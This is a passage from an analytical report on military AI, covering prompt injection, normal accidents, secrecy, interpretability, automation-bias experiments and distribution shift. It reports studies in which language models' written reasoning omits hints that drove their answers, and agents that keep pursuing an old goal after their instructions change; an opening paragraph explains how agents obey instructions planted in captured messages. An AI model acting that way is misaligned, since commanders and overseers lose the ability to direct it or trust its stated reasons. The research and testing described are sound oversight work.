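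Language models have a further weakness, because an agent that uses one may obey instructions contained in a captured message or web page. Attackers have long inserted commands into the data that ordinary programs read, but programmers can usually fix this by separating commands from data. A language model receives both as text, and its ability to tell them apart is learned. Richard and colleagues note that checking the format of incoming data does not show that its content is safe. This weakness comes closer to a difference in kind from ordinary software, but it affects only systems that act on text, which excludes, for example, a model that labels vehicles.

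### Normal accidents

Hawley took the term "normal accidents" from Charles Perrow, whose theory explains such failures without putting them in a new category. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Perrow argued that disasters are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of such systems interact in ways nobody anticipates, and one event leads to the next with little time or opportunity for people to intervene. Adding safeguards may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest, as the order to put Patriot launchers on standby did.

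On this view, AI makes systems more complex and more tightly coupled. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues that giving AI a larger role makes a system harder to understand and normal accidents more frequent. Reorganising the system can't reduce both properties, because decentralising it loosens the coupling but adds complexity, and centralising it does the reverse. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) concludes that in high-risk uses, people and AI together must work as a "high-reliability organization", the term for bodies such as aircraft-carrier crews that do dangerous work with very few disasters.

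Perrow's theory separates normal accidents, which operators cannot comprehend as they unfold, from component failures, in which a part breaks in a way they can understand. A learned system's failure can fit neither category. A model that labels a bus as a military truck is a single component and can fail without any unexpected interaction, yet nobody may be able to explain why. The theory still accounts for much of what happens once a hurried crew receives the wrong label.

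### Weak feedback and double secrecy

Another argument for separate treatment concerns armed forces more than software. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread gradually because cost, caution and regulation hold it back, much as they did electricity, but they make an exception for military AI. In *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026), Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, tries to explain the exception. If a civilian chatbot invents legal citations, a judge notices, and if a hiring tool discriminates, applicants sue. An army, by contrast, has no customers to lose, courts defer to it, secrecy doctrines block many claims, and the public seldom learns how its systems perform.

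Competition with rivals also encourages militaries to adopt AI quickly. Sullivan quotes the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy, under which the department must accept that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Exercises that use too little AI face a funding review. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, which protected it against the failure of any one product.

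Nearly all of this argument would also apply to a secret conventional missile. Sullivan shows that armed forces get weak feedback on their mistakes, which is a reason for stronger oversight of military technology in general. They do sometimes get outside feedback, as when Congress asked the General Accounting Office to investigate the failure at Dhahran. The argument is specific to learned systems only in that outside feedback matters more when engineers cannot find a fault by reading the code.

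In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks uses the phrase "double black box" for an algorithm whose reasoning its users cannot see, operating within an institution that makes its decisions in secret. *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from her book published by the Miller Center, describes how this hinders oversight. A lawyer reviewing an operation can ask an official which factors mattered, but will find it harder to learn which factors determined an algorithm's output, particularly if a contractor chose the training data. Members of Congress who gain access to a secret programme may not understand it. When something goes wrong, outsiders may not know which agency acted, and the agency may not know whether to blame its staff, its engineers or its supplier, a problem Deeks calls "double unaccountability".

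One of Deeks's examples shows how much trouble secrecy could cause without AI. The office that oversees American intelligence misunderstood how the National Security Agency's surveillance tools worked and misinformed the court that supervised them. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, Patel (2025) finds Deeks's central thesis convincing but is less sure of some of the remedies. Patel notes that others had already pointed to the combination of secrecy and opacity, and credits Deeks with showing in detail how it obstructs lawyers and legislators.

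Secrecy and opacity also make each other worse, which is the best reason to treat the double box as more than two old problems combined. People who cannot read a model can still learn about it by trying many inputs and comparing the results, as thousands of outside researchers and millions of users do with civilian chatbots. Classification reduces the number of people who can do this, which weakens the main substitute for a readable rule. Governments can loosen secrecy, and Patel points to surveillance court opinions that Congress required the executive to review for release, but declassifying a neural network would not make it intelligible.

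### The case against a separate category

Critics of the whole idea can start with people, whose decisions are opaque too. The Vincennes inquiry never established why an operator reported a descent. Sullivan, who supports special treatment for military AI, cites military researchers who attributed about half of the civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification, with confirmation bias a recurring problem. A person's explanation may be an honest reconstruction that is wrong. Models even have an advantage here: investigators can keep an exact copy, show it the same image, change one detail and see whether the label changes. They cannot rerun a sailor. (The advantage is smaller for language models, whose answers can vary between identical runs.)

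Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reply that AI fails in ways that are "distinctly and unpredictably different" from human failure, and that average human performance is therefore the wrong safety standard. Armies know roughly when people make mistakes, such as when they are tired, frightened or badly trained, and supervise them accordingly. This difference is a good reason to test a model and a recruit in different ways, but it does not show that the model is harder to explain. If the model replaces a written rule, the institution loses an explanation it used to have, but if it replaces an analyst's judgement, the earlier process was already opaque in a different way.

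Many defence officials object, more practically, that existing rules already apply to any weapon. Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons with and without AI, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues acknowledge that it addresses resilience to attack and review after updates. The law of war also applies to attacks whatever technique guides them, though states at the CCW dispute whether that is enough. Safety engineers have long set limits on failure rates without considering how a machine works internally. Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce a standard scale on which the least strict level allows failure in up to one in ten demands, and the second strictest in no more than one in 1,000. A targeting model that cannot meet the limit for its task should not enter service, and applying that rule does not require a new category for learned systems.

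People can raise this objection and still take the risks of military AI seriously. Khlaaf and Myers West, for example, want the established standards applied strictly and think many AI systems would fail them. They accuse AI companies of replacing precise safety terms with vague ones to speed up military sales.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues answer that the directive leaves out what matters for learned systems, such as how large an update must be to require another review. Richard and colleagues add that a project team can complete every required test and still lack good grounds to believe that the fielded system will behave as it did in the trials. Both points are sound reasons to write more detailed test rules, but neither requires a separate legal class of weapon.

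A category based on technique may also go out of date quickly. The political theorist Elke Schwarz (2024) describes AI as an impermanent technique. She cites an estimate that drone systems need updates every six to 12 weeks to remain effective, and observes that language models brought new problems, such as invented facts, before anyone had solved the old ones. Rules that follow the latest technique will arrive late. The categories used in the literature on military AI have already changed. In May 2025 Simmons-Edler and colleagues separated machine learning from everything else. By August 2026 Richard and colleagues had grouped classical machine learning with rule-based software and excluded both, confining their analysis to agents.

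Defenders can avoid most of this by defining the category through properties that matter to a reviewer, such as whether anyone can state the rule behind an output and whether the system can change without a new approval. Simmons-Edler and colleagues come close to this by calling for criteria based on behaviour, although their first criterion still requires machine learning. A test based on properties would still apply if the technique changed. It would also cover some conventional software that has grown too complex to understand, which would help prevent accidents but is hard to square with the view that learned systems are unique.

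### Kind or degree for each failure

The opacity of learned systems differs in kind from anything in conventional automation only in that investigators may find no stated rule behind a particular output. If researchers learn to translate a model's parameters into reasons that an inquiry can check, the difference will become one of degree.

Behavioural drift in learned systems differs mostly in degree from drift in conventional software. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) warns that a system that was ready at deployment can become "un-ready" later, as the Patriot battery at Dhahran did. Conventional software was also updated in the field. Parnas describes programmers travelling to Navy ships by helicopter, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. But those programmers could compare two versions of the code and concentrate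 their tests on the lines that had changed. Comparing two versions of a neural network shows that millions of numbers have changed, but not which vehicles it will now label differently. In this one respect, opacity makes drift different in kind. Drift may also be harder to correct in long-running agents. Restarting the Patriot computer took about a minute, but erasing an agent's memory may also erase the work that made it useful.

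Escalatory misuse of learned systems differs at most in degree from misuse of older tools. Commanders who strike more targets because a tool finds them faster could do the same with more analysts or a better conventional database. Sullivan points out that the law weighs expected civilian harm strike by strike, so a longer list of lawful targets can raise the total number of deaths without a single unlawful attack. This is true however the list was made. False outputs that push leaders towards war also predate learned systems, as when a 46-cent chip caused false warnings in 1980. Language models that advise commanders may be an exception, because they can recommend a response and give reasons for it, which the warning computers did not do. Experiments are needed to find out whether these models tend to recommend escalation, because arguments about their design cannot settle the question.

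## Experiments on opacity and human supervision

The strongest argument for treating learned systems as different in kind is that investigators may find no rule behind an output. How long that remains true depends on how well researchers can explain what a network did, which they can now measure in several ways. Armed forces also rely on a human in the loop, a person who must approve an output before anyone acts on it. Researchers have also tested people in this role, at first mostly civilians and more recently cadets and serving soldiers.

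### Attributing a label to parts of an image

Suppose a model labels a photograph of a bus "military truck" with a score of 0.92. The simplest way to find out why is occlusion. An analyst covers one patch of the photograph with grey, runs the model again to get a new score, and repeats this for every patch. If covering the windows lowers the score to 0.90 and covering the luggage on the roof lowers it to 0.35, the luggage mattered more. Gradient methods, which are faster, calculate how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Both methods produce a heat map of the areas that influenced the label.

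A heat map shows which part of an image the model relied on, but not what it used there, which could be the luggage's shape, colour or shadow. It can also miss evidence. For example, a model might give "tank" a score of 1 if it detects a gun barrel or tracks, and 0 if it detects neither. When both are visible, covering either one alone leaves the score at 1, so occlusion suggests that neither mattered. Shapley values, a method from game theory, instead average each part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. Whichever part is added first raises the score from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each part gets a value of 0.5. Both calculations are correct, but they give an investigator different explanations of the same decision.

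Some heat maps barely depend on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the parameters of trained networks with random numbers, erasing what the networks had learned. Several popular methods still produced very similar maps, while the maps from other methods changed as they should. An officer who saw a neat outline of a truck on the screen could not tell from the outline which kind of method had produced it.

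### Reading a network's neurons

Mechanistic interpretability, a more ambitious approach, tries to work out what happens inside the network. A neuron, the network's basic unit, multiplies numbers from earlier neurons by learned weights, adds them up and passes on a result called its activation. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers run many inputs through the network and collect those that activate it most. They guess what these inputs have in common and test the guess on new ones. Then they switch the neuron off, or force its activation up, and see whether the output changes as expected. They need this last step because a neuron can respond to wheels, for example, without affecting the label the network assigns.

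In one discouraging early result, a single neuron in InceptionV1, an image model from 2014, responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that a network with too few neurons for all the concepts it needs will store unrelated concepts in the same neurons, an idea known as superposition. They began to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, that rewrites the first network's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a long list, and they studied these features instead of the neurons. But the autoencoder can be wrong too, and researchers often can't tell from the usual overall scores whether a feature reflects something the original network learned.

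Several results from 2026 suggest that researchers may not need this extra step. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that tracing a language model's output through its ordinary neurons gave as compact an account as tracing it through autoencoder features.

In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay presented as a working hypothesis. Cammarata, who helped establish the older view, now thinks InceptionV1's design and weak research tools caused most of the confusion. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same model size and training data. The cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape shared by cats and cars, according to *Media Monitor*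 (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review. Cammarata also thinks researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

A second Goodfire post reported a compatible result for language models, where most neurons fire in only one kind of context, for one reason that researchers can name. Goodfire also reported that removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in one kind of language model raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a forum post that describes this work, finds it careful but points out that outsiders can't tell whether the techniques apply to commercial models with secret designs.

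*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of leading models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 99 per cent can both be right, because a researcher may be able to name what nearly every neuron responds to and still not know how millions of them combine to produce a decision.

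### A language model's stated reasons

A language model that advises a commander can write out its reasoning, which seems to provide the explanation that an image model lacks. Researchers can test whether this reasoning is accurate by adding a known influence on the model's answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning acknowledges the hints that influence their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was present, the hint had very probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. These percentages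 are out of date because newer models have replaced both, but a headquarters can still use the method on any model it can run both with and without a hint.

This problem could easily mislead staff officers. A model might recommend a strike because an intelligence summary contains the words "confirmed hostile", while its written reasoning covers the vehicle's speed and position. The officers could check those details, find them correct and never learn that the recommendation depended on two words from an unreliable source. Deleting the words and running the model again would expose the dependence, but officers would do this only if they already suspected it.

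### What a targeting officer would gain

If these methods worked on the model that mislabelled the bus, they would mainly help the people who approve systems and investigate accidents. Before approval, reviewers could look for neurons that respond to trees and push the output towards "tank". After a mistaken strike, investigators could identify the neurons behind the label and check whether switching them off changes it. They would then have part of the explanation they now lack, and learned systems would come closer to differing from other systems only in how opaque they are.

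An officer with a minute to approve a strike would gain less from an explanation. A note that the model relied on a long flat roof and large wheels is helpful if it reminds the officer that buses have these too. It doesn't show how often the model is wrong about such vehicles, which only tests in similar conditions can establish. The explanation also isn't independent evidence for the label, because both come from the same image. If the enemy has disguised a vehicle, the explanation can describe the model's calculation accurately even though the label is wrong.

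Cammarata studied image classifiers and language models, not targeting systems. An armed force would have to repeat the work on its own classified models, and far fewer people could check the results.

### Experiments with civilians

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) tested how about 9,000 adults used advice in a simple military task. The participants came from nine countries in North America, Europe, Asia and Oceania, including Russia and China. They learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail, practised five times with feedback, and then identified ten more aircraft with ten or seven seconds for each. In most rounds, after they answered, an AI or a human analyst offered an identification that was randomly right or wrong, and they could change their answer.

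Participants switched their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the predicted chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this pattern as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

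However, switching is an imperfect measure of automation bias because it includes people who correct a mistake. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. People who do hardly better than chance have good reason to take advice, particularly from an adviser that the researchers describe as well tested.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested a more serious decision in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They asked participants to choose whether to fire a missile and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. Participants first saw eight images in succession, each shown for about two-thirds of a second with a symbol for "enemy" or "civilian". One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer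 at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire.

One experiment took place in a university laboratory and the other online:

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision on whether to fire when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
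| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot disagreed in half the trials, and participants almost never changed their minds when it agreed. Its random advice therefore probably lowered accuracy across all the laboratory trials by about nine percentage points, which is half the drop in the table but still a large loss. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online, people changed their identification 67.9 per cent of the time when a humanoid robot disagreed and 65.1 per cent of the time when a plain machine disagreed through a text box.

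Neither experiment included a human adviser, so they can't show that people trust machines more than they would trust a confident colleague. Participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right, so they had little chance of discovering that its advice was worthless. Holbrook and colleagues state that the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. They suggest making people deliberate before they see a machine's recommendation, but their participants had committed to an answer, with no time limit, before the robot advised them, and most still gave it up.

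### Experiments with military participants

Civilians' results may be a poor guide to how officers behave. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country study. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the researchers estimated switching rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores, attitudes to AI and other differences.

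Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. This is sensible behaviour, and it suggests that officers can make good use of test results even if nobody can explain the model.

The study cannot show that military training made the difference, because the cadets and civilians differed in other ways. The cadets were volunteers who earned a small course bonus, and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the civilians. They also did much better at the task during practice, getting 77 per cent correct against the civilians' 52 per cent.

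Another of the study's findings is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine, was much more common than automation bias. But they counted advice as followed only if a participant switched. The 516 cadet trials in this analysis are almost exactly as many as the cadets would have had with AI advice in the five easier rounds:

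236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519

The count of rejections therefore probably includes many cadets who were right from the start and whose answer the AI simply confirmed.

Algorithm aversion can be dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes, whose crew disregarded accurate data from Aegis. Better evidence of algorithm aversion in soldiers comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which used a replica of a real targeting tool in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Yahli Shereshevsky, a legal scholar and one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the tool, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral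 damage. The researchers found no automation bias.

This result counts against the common assumption that soldiers defer to machines more than to people, but it doesn't show that they examine advice from either carefully enough. If officers approved nine in ten bad recommendations from colleagues and eight in ten from software, they would show algorithm aversion and still approve most of the bad recommendations. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

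Longer contact with a machine adviser doesn't seem to give it special authority either. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human assistant in a simulated command centre. The cadets then faced a dilemma about how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice. When the assistant recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, about half of each group changed their answer (20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human). Of these 30, 28 changed it again when the assistant gave the opposite advice. The study had no group that answered three times without advice, so it is unclear how many would have changed their answers anyway.

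The Australian Army Research Centre describes experiments that placed people in realistic simulations and recorded what they did, whereas earlier research had relied on surveys. The findings suggest that some people may give an AI tool's data no weight. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at two American war colleges about AI in strategic decisions and found that their trust depended on a mixture of technical, operational and oversight considerations. The survey recorded what officers would like from a system, but it did not test how they would treat its advice in practice.

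### Whether explanations improve decisions

In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information about a recommendation removed the gap between the tool and human officers. The researchers interpret this as a sign of more thoughtful evaluation. It could also mean that the extra detail made people more willing to approve whatever the tool proposed. Distinguishing between these interpretations requires measuring separately how often people accept correct and wrong recommendations, with and without explanations.

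One overall score isn't enough to judge whether explanations improve officers' decisions. In an invented example, a tool proposes 100 targets, of which 90 are lawful and 10 are mistakes. Without explanations, officers approve 80 per cent of the lawful targets and 40 per cent of the mistakes. With explanations, they trust the tool more and approve 90 per cent of both. Their correct decisions rise from 78 to 82, but the number of mistakes they approve also rises, from 4 to 9.

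| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful targets approved | 72 | 81 |
| Mistakes approved | 4 | 9 |
| Correct decisions out of 100 | 78 | 82 |

The officers now make more correct decisions overall, so a developer could truthfully report an improvement, even though the officers also strike more than twice as many wrong targets.

Explanations may work best when they prompt people to check something for themselves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that the most effective designs against automation bias encourage users to question an output and verify it independently. The review also found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A heat map that highlights the luggage on the roof might prompt an officer to look at the vehicle again, but it can also reassure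 an officer who only wants confirmation that the software's output had some basis.

### Whether a human in the loop cures opacity

Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry that operators cannot understand or audit a targeting model, and also that they will trust it too much. In the experiments, whether people deferred to a wrong machine seems to have depended largely on whether they could check its answer. Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a briefly shown symbol, and most deferred. In the easier aircraft rounds, people could compare wings and tails with a guide, and fewer than one in five switched to a wrong AI answer. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because some people in the aircraft task had already chosen the same wrong answer as the AI and so could not switch to it. But real events fit the same pattern. NORAD's officers could look at data straight from the satellites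 in 1979, while the Patriot crew in Kuwait had no working second source.

A person with good independent evidence can therefore catch an error without understanding the model. This reduces the harm from opacity, but the model remains opaque. If an officer sees that the "truck" is a bus and cancels the strike, nobody has learned why the model mislabelled it or which other vehicles it will get wrong. If the officer approves the strike, an inquiry has to explain both the model's label and the officer's decision. People also cannot be relied on to notice when a machine's answers have no sound basis. Holbrook's robot gave random answers, yet participants rated its intelligence at about four out of five.

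Officers in a war might do better or worse than the people in these studies. Real deaths might make them more careful, while exhaustion and pressure from commanders might make them more likely to accept a recommendation. They would often work in teams, with intelligence files and legal advisers, rather than alone with a picture and a ten-second limit. They would also use the same tool for months, which a 12-minute survey cannot reproduce. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies, so a tool that is nearly always right may leave users less alert to the rare case when it is wrong.

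The aircraft experiments also measured only what people do with advice they receive. A targeting tool can fail by giving no warning, for example if it doesn't flag the civilians in a building and the officer therefore never looks for them.

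## Measurements of behavioural drift

The West Point cadets followed an AI adviser more readily when researchers described it as extensively tested. Relying on testing in this way is sensible only while the results still apply to the system in use. Results can become outdated if conditions change while the model stays the same, if the supplier changes the model, or if an agent's behaviour shifts during a long task.

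### When the world changes

Write x for what a model receives, such as an image, and y for the correct label, such as "military" or "civilian". P(x, y) is the probability of meeting each combination of image and label in testing, and Q(x, y) is the same probability in use. Distribution shift means that the two differ:

P(x, y) ≠ Q(x, y)

The model still gives any particular image the same label as before, but its error rate can change because that rate is an average over the images it is given. Use does not make a fixed model less accurate, although people sometimes describe drift that way. A model left in storage for a year while the war changed would perform just as badly afterwards as one in daily use.

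*An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) distinguishes covariate shift, in which the setting changes, from semantic shift, in which new kinds of object appear. Statisticians also recognise label shift and concept shift:

| Type | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each kind of image occurs; the right label for a given image stays the same | Snow covers the vehicles |
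| Label shift | How common each kind of object is | The front moves into a busy town |
| Concept shift | The right label for the same image | The enemy starts to carry troops in ordinary buses |
| Semantic shift | The list of labels the model would need | The enemy fields a new type of vehicle |

Label shift is the easiest to overlook, because the model can go on recognising each kind of vehicle as well as ever. Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilian ones. An army uses it first on a battlefield where 20 per cent of vehicles are military, and then in a town where 2 per cent are. For every 1,000 vehicles:

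| | Battlefield | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles present | 200 | 20 |
| Military vehicles flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 40 | 49 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 180 ÷ 220 ≈ 82% | 18 ÷ 67 ≈ 27% |
| Share of all vehicles labelled correctly | 94% | 95% |

Officers who learned on the battlefield that four in five alarms were correct would now be wrong to rely on them, because most are false. The detector's overall accuracy has still risen slightly, because there are more civilian vehicles and it labels most of those correctly. A report that gave only overall accuracy would hide the problem.

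The army could notice a change without checking any vehicles, because the detector used to flag 22 per cent of them and now flags 6.7 per cent. But the same drop would occur if a fifth of the vehicles were still military and the detector now found only 13.5 per cent of those. To tell whether fewer vehicles are military or the detector has got worse, someone has to find out what the vehicles were.

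### How many outcomes an army must check

Suppose a model used to label 90 per cent of vehicles correctly and now manages 80 per cent. To discover this, the army needs verified outcomes, cases in which someone has established independently what the vehicle was. Statisticians usually accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm about a model that hasn't changed (5 per cent significance) and ask for an 80 per cent chance of catching a real change (80 per cent power). For a test that looks for change in either direction, these choices correspond to the standard values 1.96 and 0.84, and the number of outcomes needed is approximately:

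n = [(1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 86

Smaller changes are much harder to detect. Detecting a fall from 90 to 85 per cent takes about 316 outcomes. The calculation also assumes that the army knows the old figure exactly. If it has only an estimate from a sample, it needs about 199 outcomes from before the change and 199 from after.

GZERO Media (2026) reports that Maven Smart System, the American military's main AI targeting platform, could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models were added and 5,000 afterwards. At the higher rate, it would process 86 in about 25 minutes. But processing a target does not verify it, and according to the same account, the speed is eroding people's ability to cross-check. If an army establishes the truth in one case out of ten, it needs 860 cases to obtain 86 verified ones, all from after the change. Including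 older cases makes the fall look smaller. If half of the sample dates from before the first snow, a drop from 90 to 80 per cent appears as a drop to 85, and the army again needs more than 300 verified cases.

The cases that get verified are also a poor sample. When an officer rejects a recommendation, usually nobody checks the vehicle. A vehicle that the model missed may never enter the records. Strikes are the most likely to receive a follow-up, but they destroy part of the evidence. The Dhahran clock error was easier to track because anyone with the code could calculate its growth without waiting for outcomes.

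### Target recognition in snow, fog and jungle

The platform grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reprints the opening of a Bloomberg report about an exercise in North Carolina in the summer of 2020. In the exercise, software picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images, soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

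Conditions in Ukraine were less favourable. York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, repeated Bloomberg's figures that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, falling to 30 per cent in snow. The algorithms have since been trained further, so these figures are out of date, but they remain among the few public numbers on a fielded system.

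Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, gave more detail in a 2026 interview with The Wire China. Once the algorithms worked tolerably in deserts, the military tried them in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different. Accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower. In Ukraine, detection scores dropped to between 10 and 30 per cent. The algorithms also failed to distinguish tanks that had lost their turrets, so they couldn't assess battle damage, which is one way an army might have verified its earlier strikes.

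The Americans responded by collecting new satellite images, including some of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv. In the Carnegie Endowment podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes suppliers retraining the algorithms overnight. She told The Wire China that the scores then began to recover, but that this took time. The two accounts are consistent if each round of training was quick but a good model took several rounds.

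None of these accounts defines "accuracy", which could mean the share of tanks found or the share of alarms that were correct. The two can differ widely, as the example of the town shows. Manson also says that Maven's developers struggled to judge their algorithms partly because they had no human baseline, which is hard to reconcile with the soldiers' 84 per cent unless that figure came from a separate test. The figures are good evidence that accuracy fell substantially after a change of surroundings, but weak evidence of the exact size of the fall.

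Controlled studies of civilian image models support the general pattern. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) tested classifiers on traffic signs with increasing amounts of snow. All did well in light snow. In the heaviest snow, ordinary classifiers lost nearly 40 per cent of their accuracy, while those trained on harder versions of the same images, with no new photographs, lost 20 to 25 per cent.

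*CNS-Bench* (2025) used generated images to make the weather gradually worse. Accuracy began to fall only beyond a certain severity, and fog reduced it the most. A model that passes a test in light mist may therefore already be close to the point where it starts to fail. Accuracy dropped more on a collection of real photographs. The researchers suspect that these photographs differed in quality, size and noise as well as in weather, and a model used by an army would face all of these differences at once.

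Good photographs of adverse weather are scarce, even for ordinary roads. According to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), one widely used collection, Foggy Driving, has 101 real images. If each counted as one trial, a measured accuracy of 80 per cent would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. Researchers often add artificial fog to clear images instead, which gives them more data but tests the model on fog generated by a formula.

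The same paper investigates lowering the detector's confidence threshold, a remedy that needs no retraining. A detector gives each possible object a confidence score and reports only those that score above the threshold. Fog lowers the scores, so the detector reports fewer real objects. A lower threshold recovers some of them but also produces more false alarms. That trade-off may be acceptable on a road, but in the town with few military vehicles, where most alarms are already wrong, extra false alarms could put more civilian vehicles on a target list.

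In November 2026, *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) still called the robustness of modern detectors "insufficiently characterised". Its design is a useful example for military testers to follow. The researchers train detectors only on clear daytime scenes and then test them in fog, rain, snow and darkness, so any drop in performance reflects the change in conditions rather than a difference in training.

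### When the model changes

Retraining brought Maven's scores in Ukraine back up, but an update can also introduce errors. For example, an army might test an old and a new model on 1,000 vehicle images whose correct labels it knows, and find that the old model labels 900 correctly and the new one 920. The new model might have corrected 60 errors and made 40 new ones, so 100 vehicles would now receive a different label.

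Testers can find those 100 images by running both versions and listing the disagreements. This makes drift caused by an update the easiest kind to measure, because nobody needs to wait for battlefield outcomes. The comparison works only for situations that the stored images cover, and only if the army knows about the update and still has the old version.

Customers can't assume they know which version of a model they are using. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) tested 12 commercial and open language models in March and April 2026. Gamage requested some of them, including GPT-4o, by a general name, and the provider supplied whichever version it was running at the time. A military headquarters that bought a model on those terms could test one version and be using another within days.

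Repeated tuning can also weaken a model in conditions that its validation does not cover. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a model trained on many landscapes but validated only in temperate Europe. Each time the developers adjust it to improve the validation results, they may fit it more closely to Europe and weaken it elsewhere, including in places that its training data covered, while its average score on the validation images keeps improving. A test guidebook from the U.S. Department of Defense (2025) describes a related difficulty, which is that configurations change so quickly that evaluators find it hard to generalise from any particular test.

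A language model's behaviour can differ greatly between versions, and even between settings of the same version. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had several models run a simulated investment fund for profit, then changed the standing instructions after 15 steps to make low emissions the goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit in its standard mode, but usually switched to the new goal with its reasoning mode on. The equivalent for a military planning agent would be following a commander's new order in one mode but ignoring it in another.

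A model could do well on one such test and badly on another. Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably switched goals when its standing instructions changed, but it mostly followed the user when a user's message contradicted those instructions. A reviewer who tested an update on only one of these behaviours could easily approve a model that had become worse at the other.

### When a long task changes an agent's conduct

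A language-model agent works from its context, a growing record of instructions, messages and results. Researchers call it goal drift when an agent departs from its original instructions, and they have measured it mostly in simulated offices.

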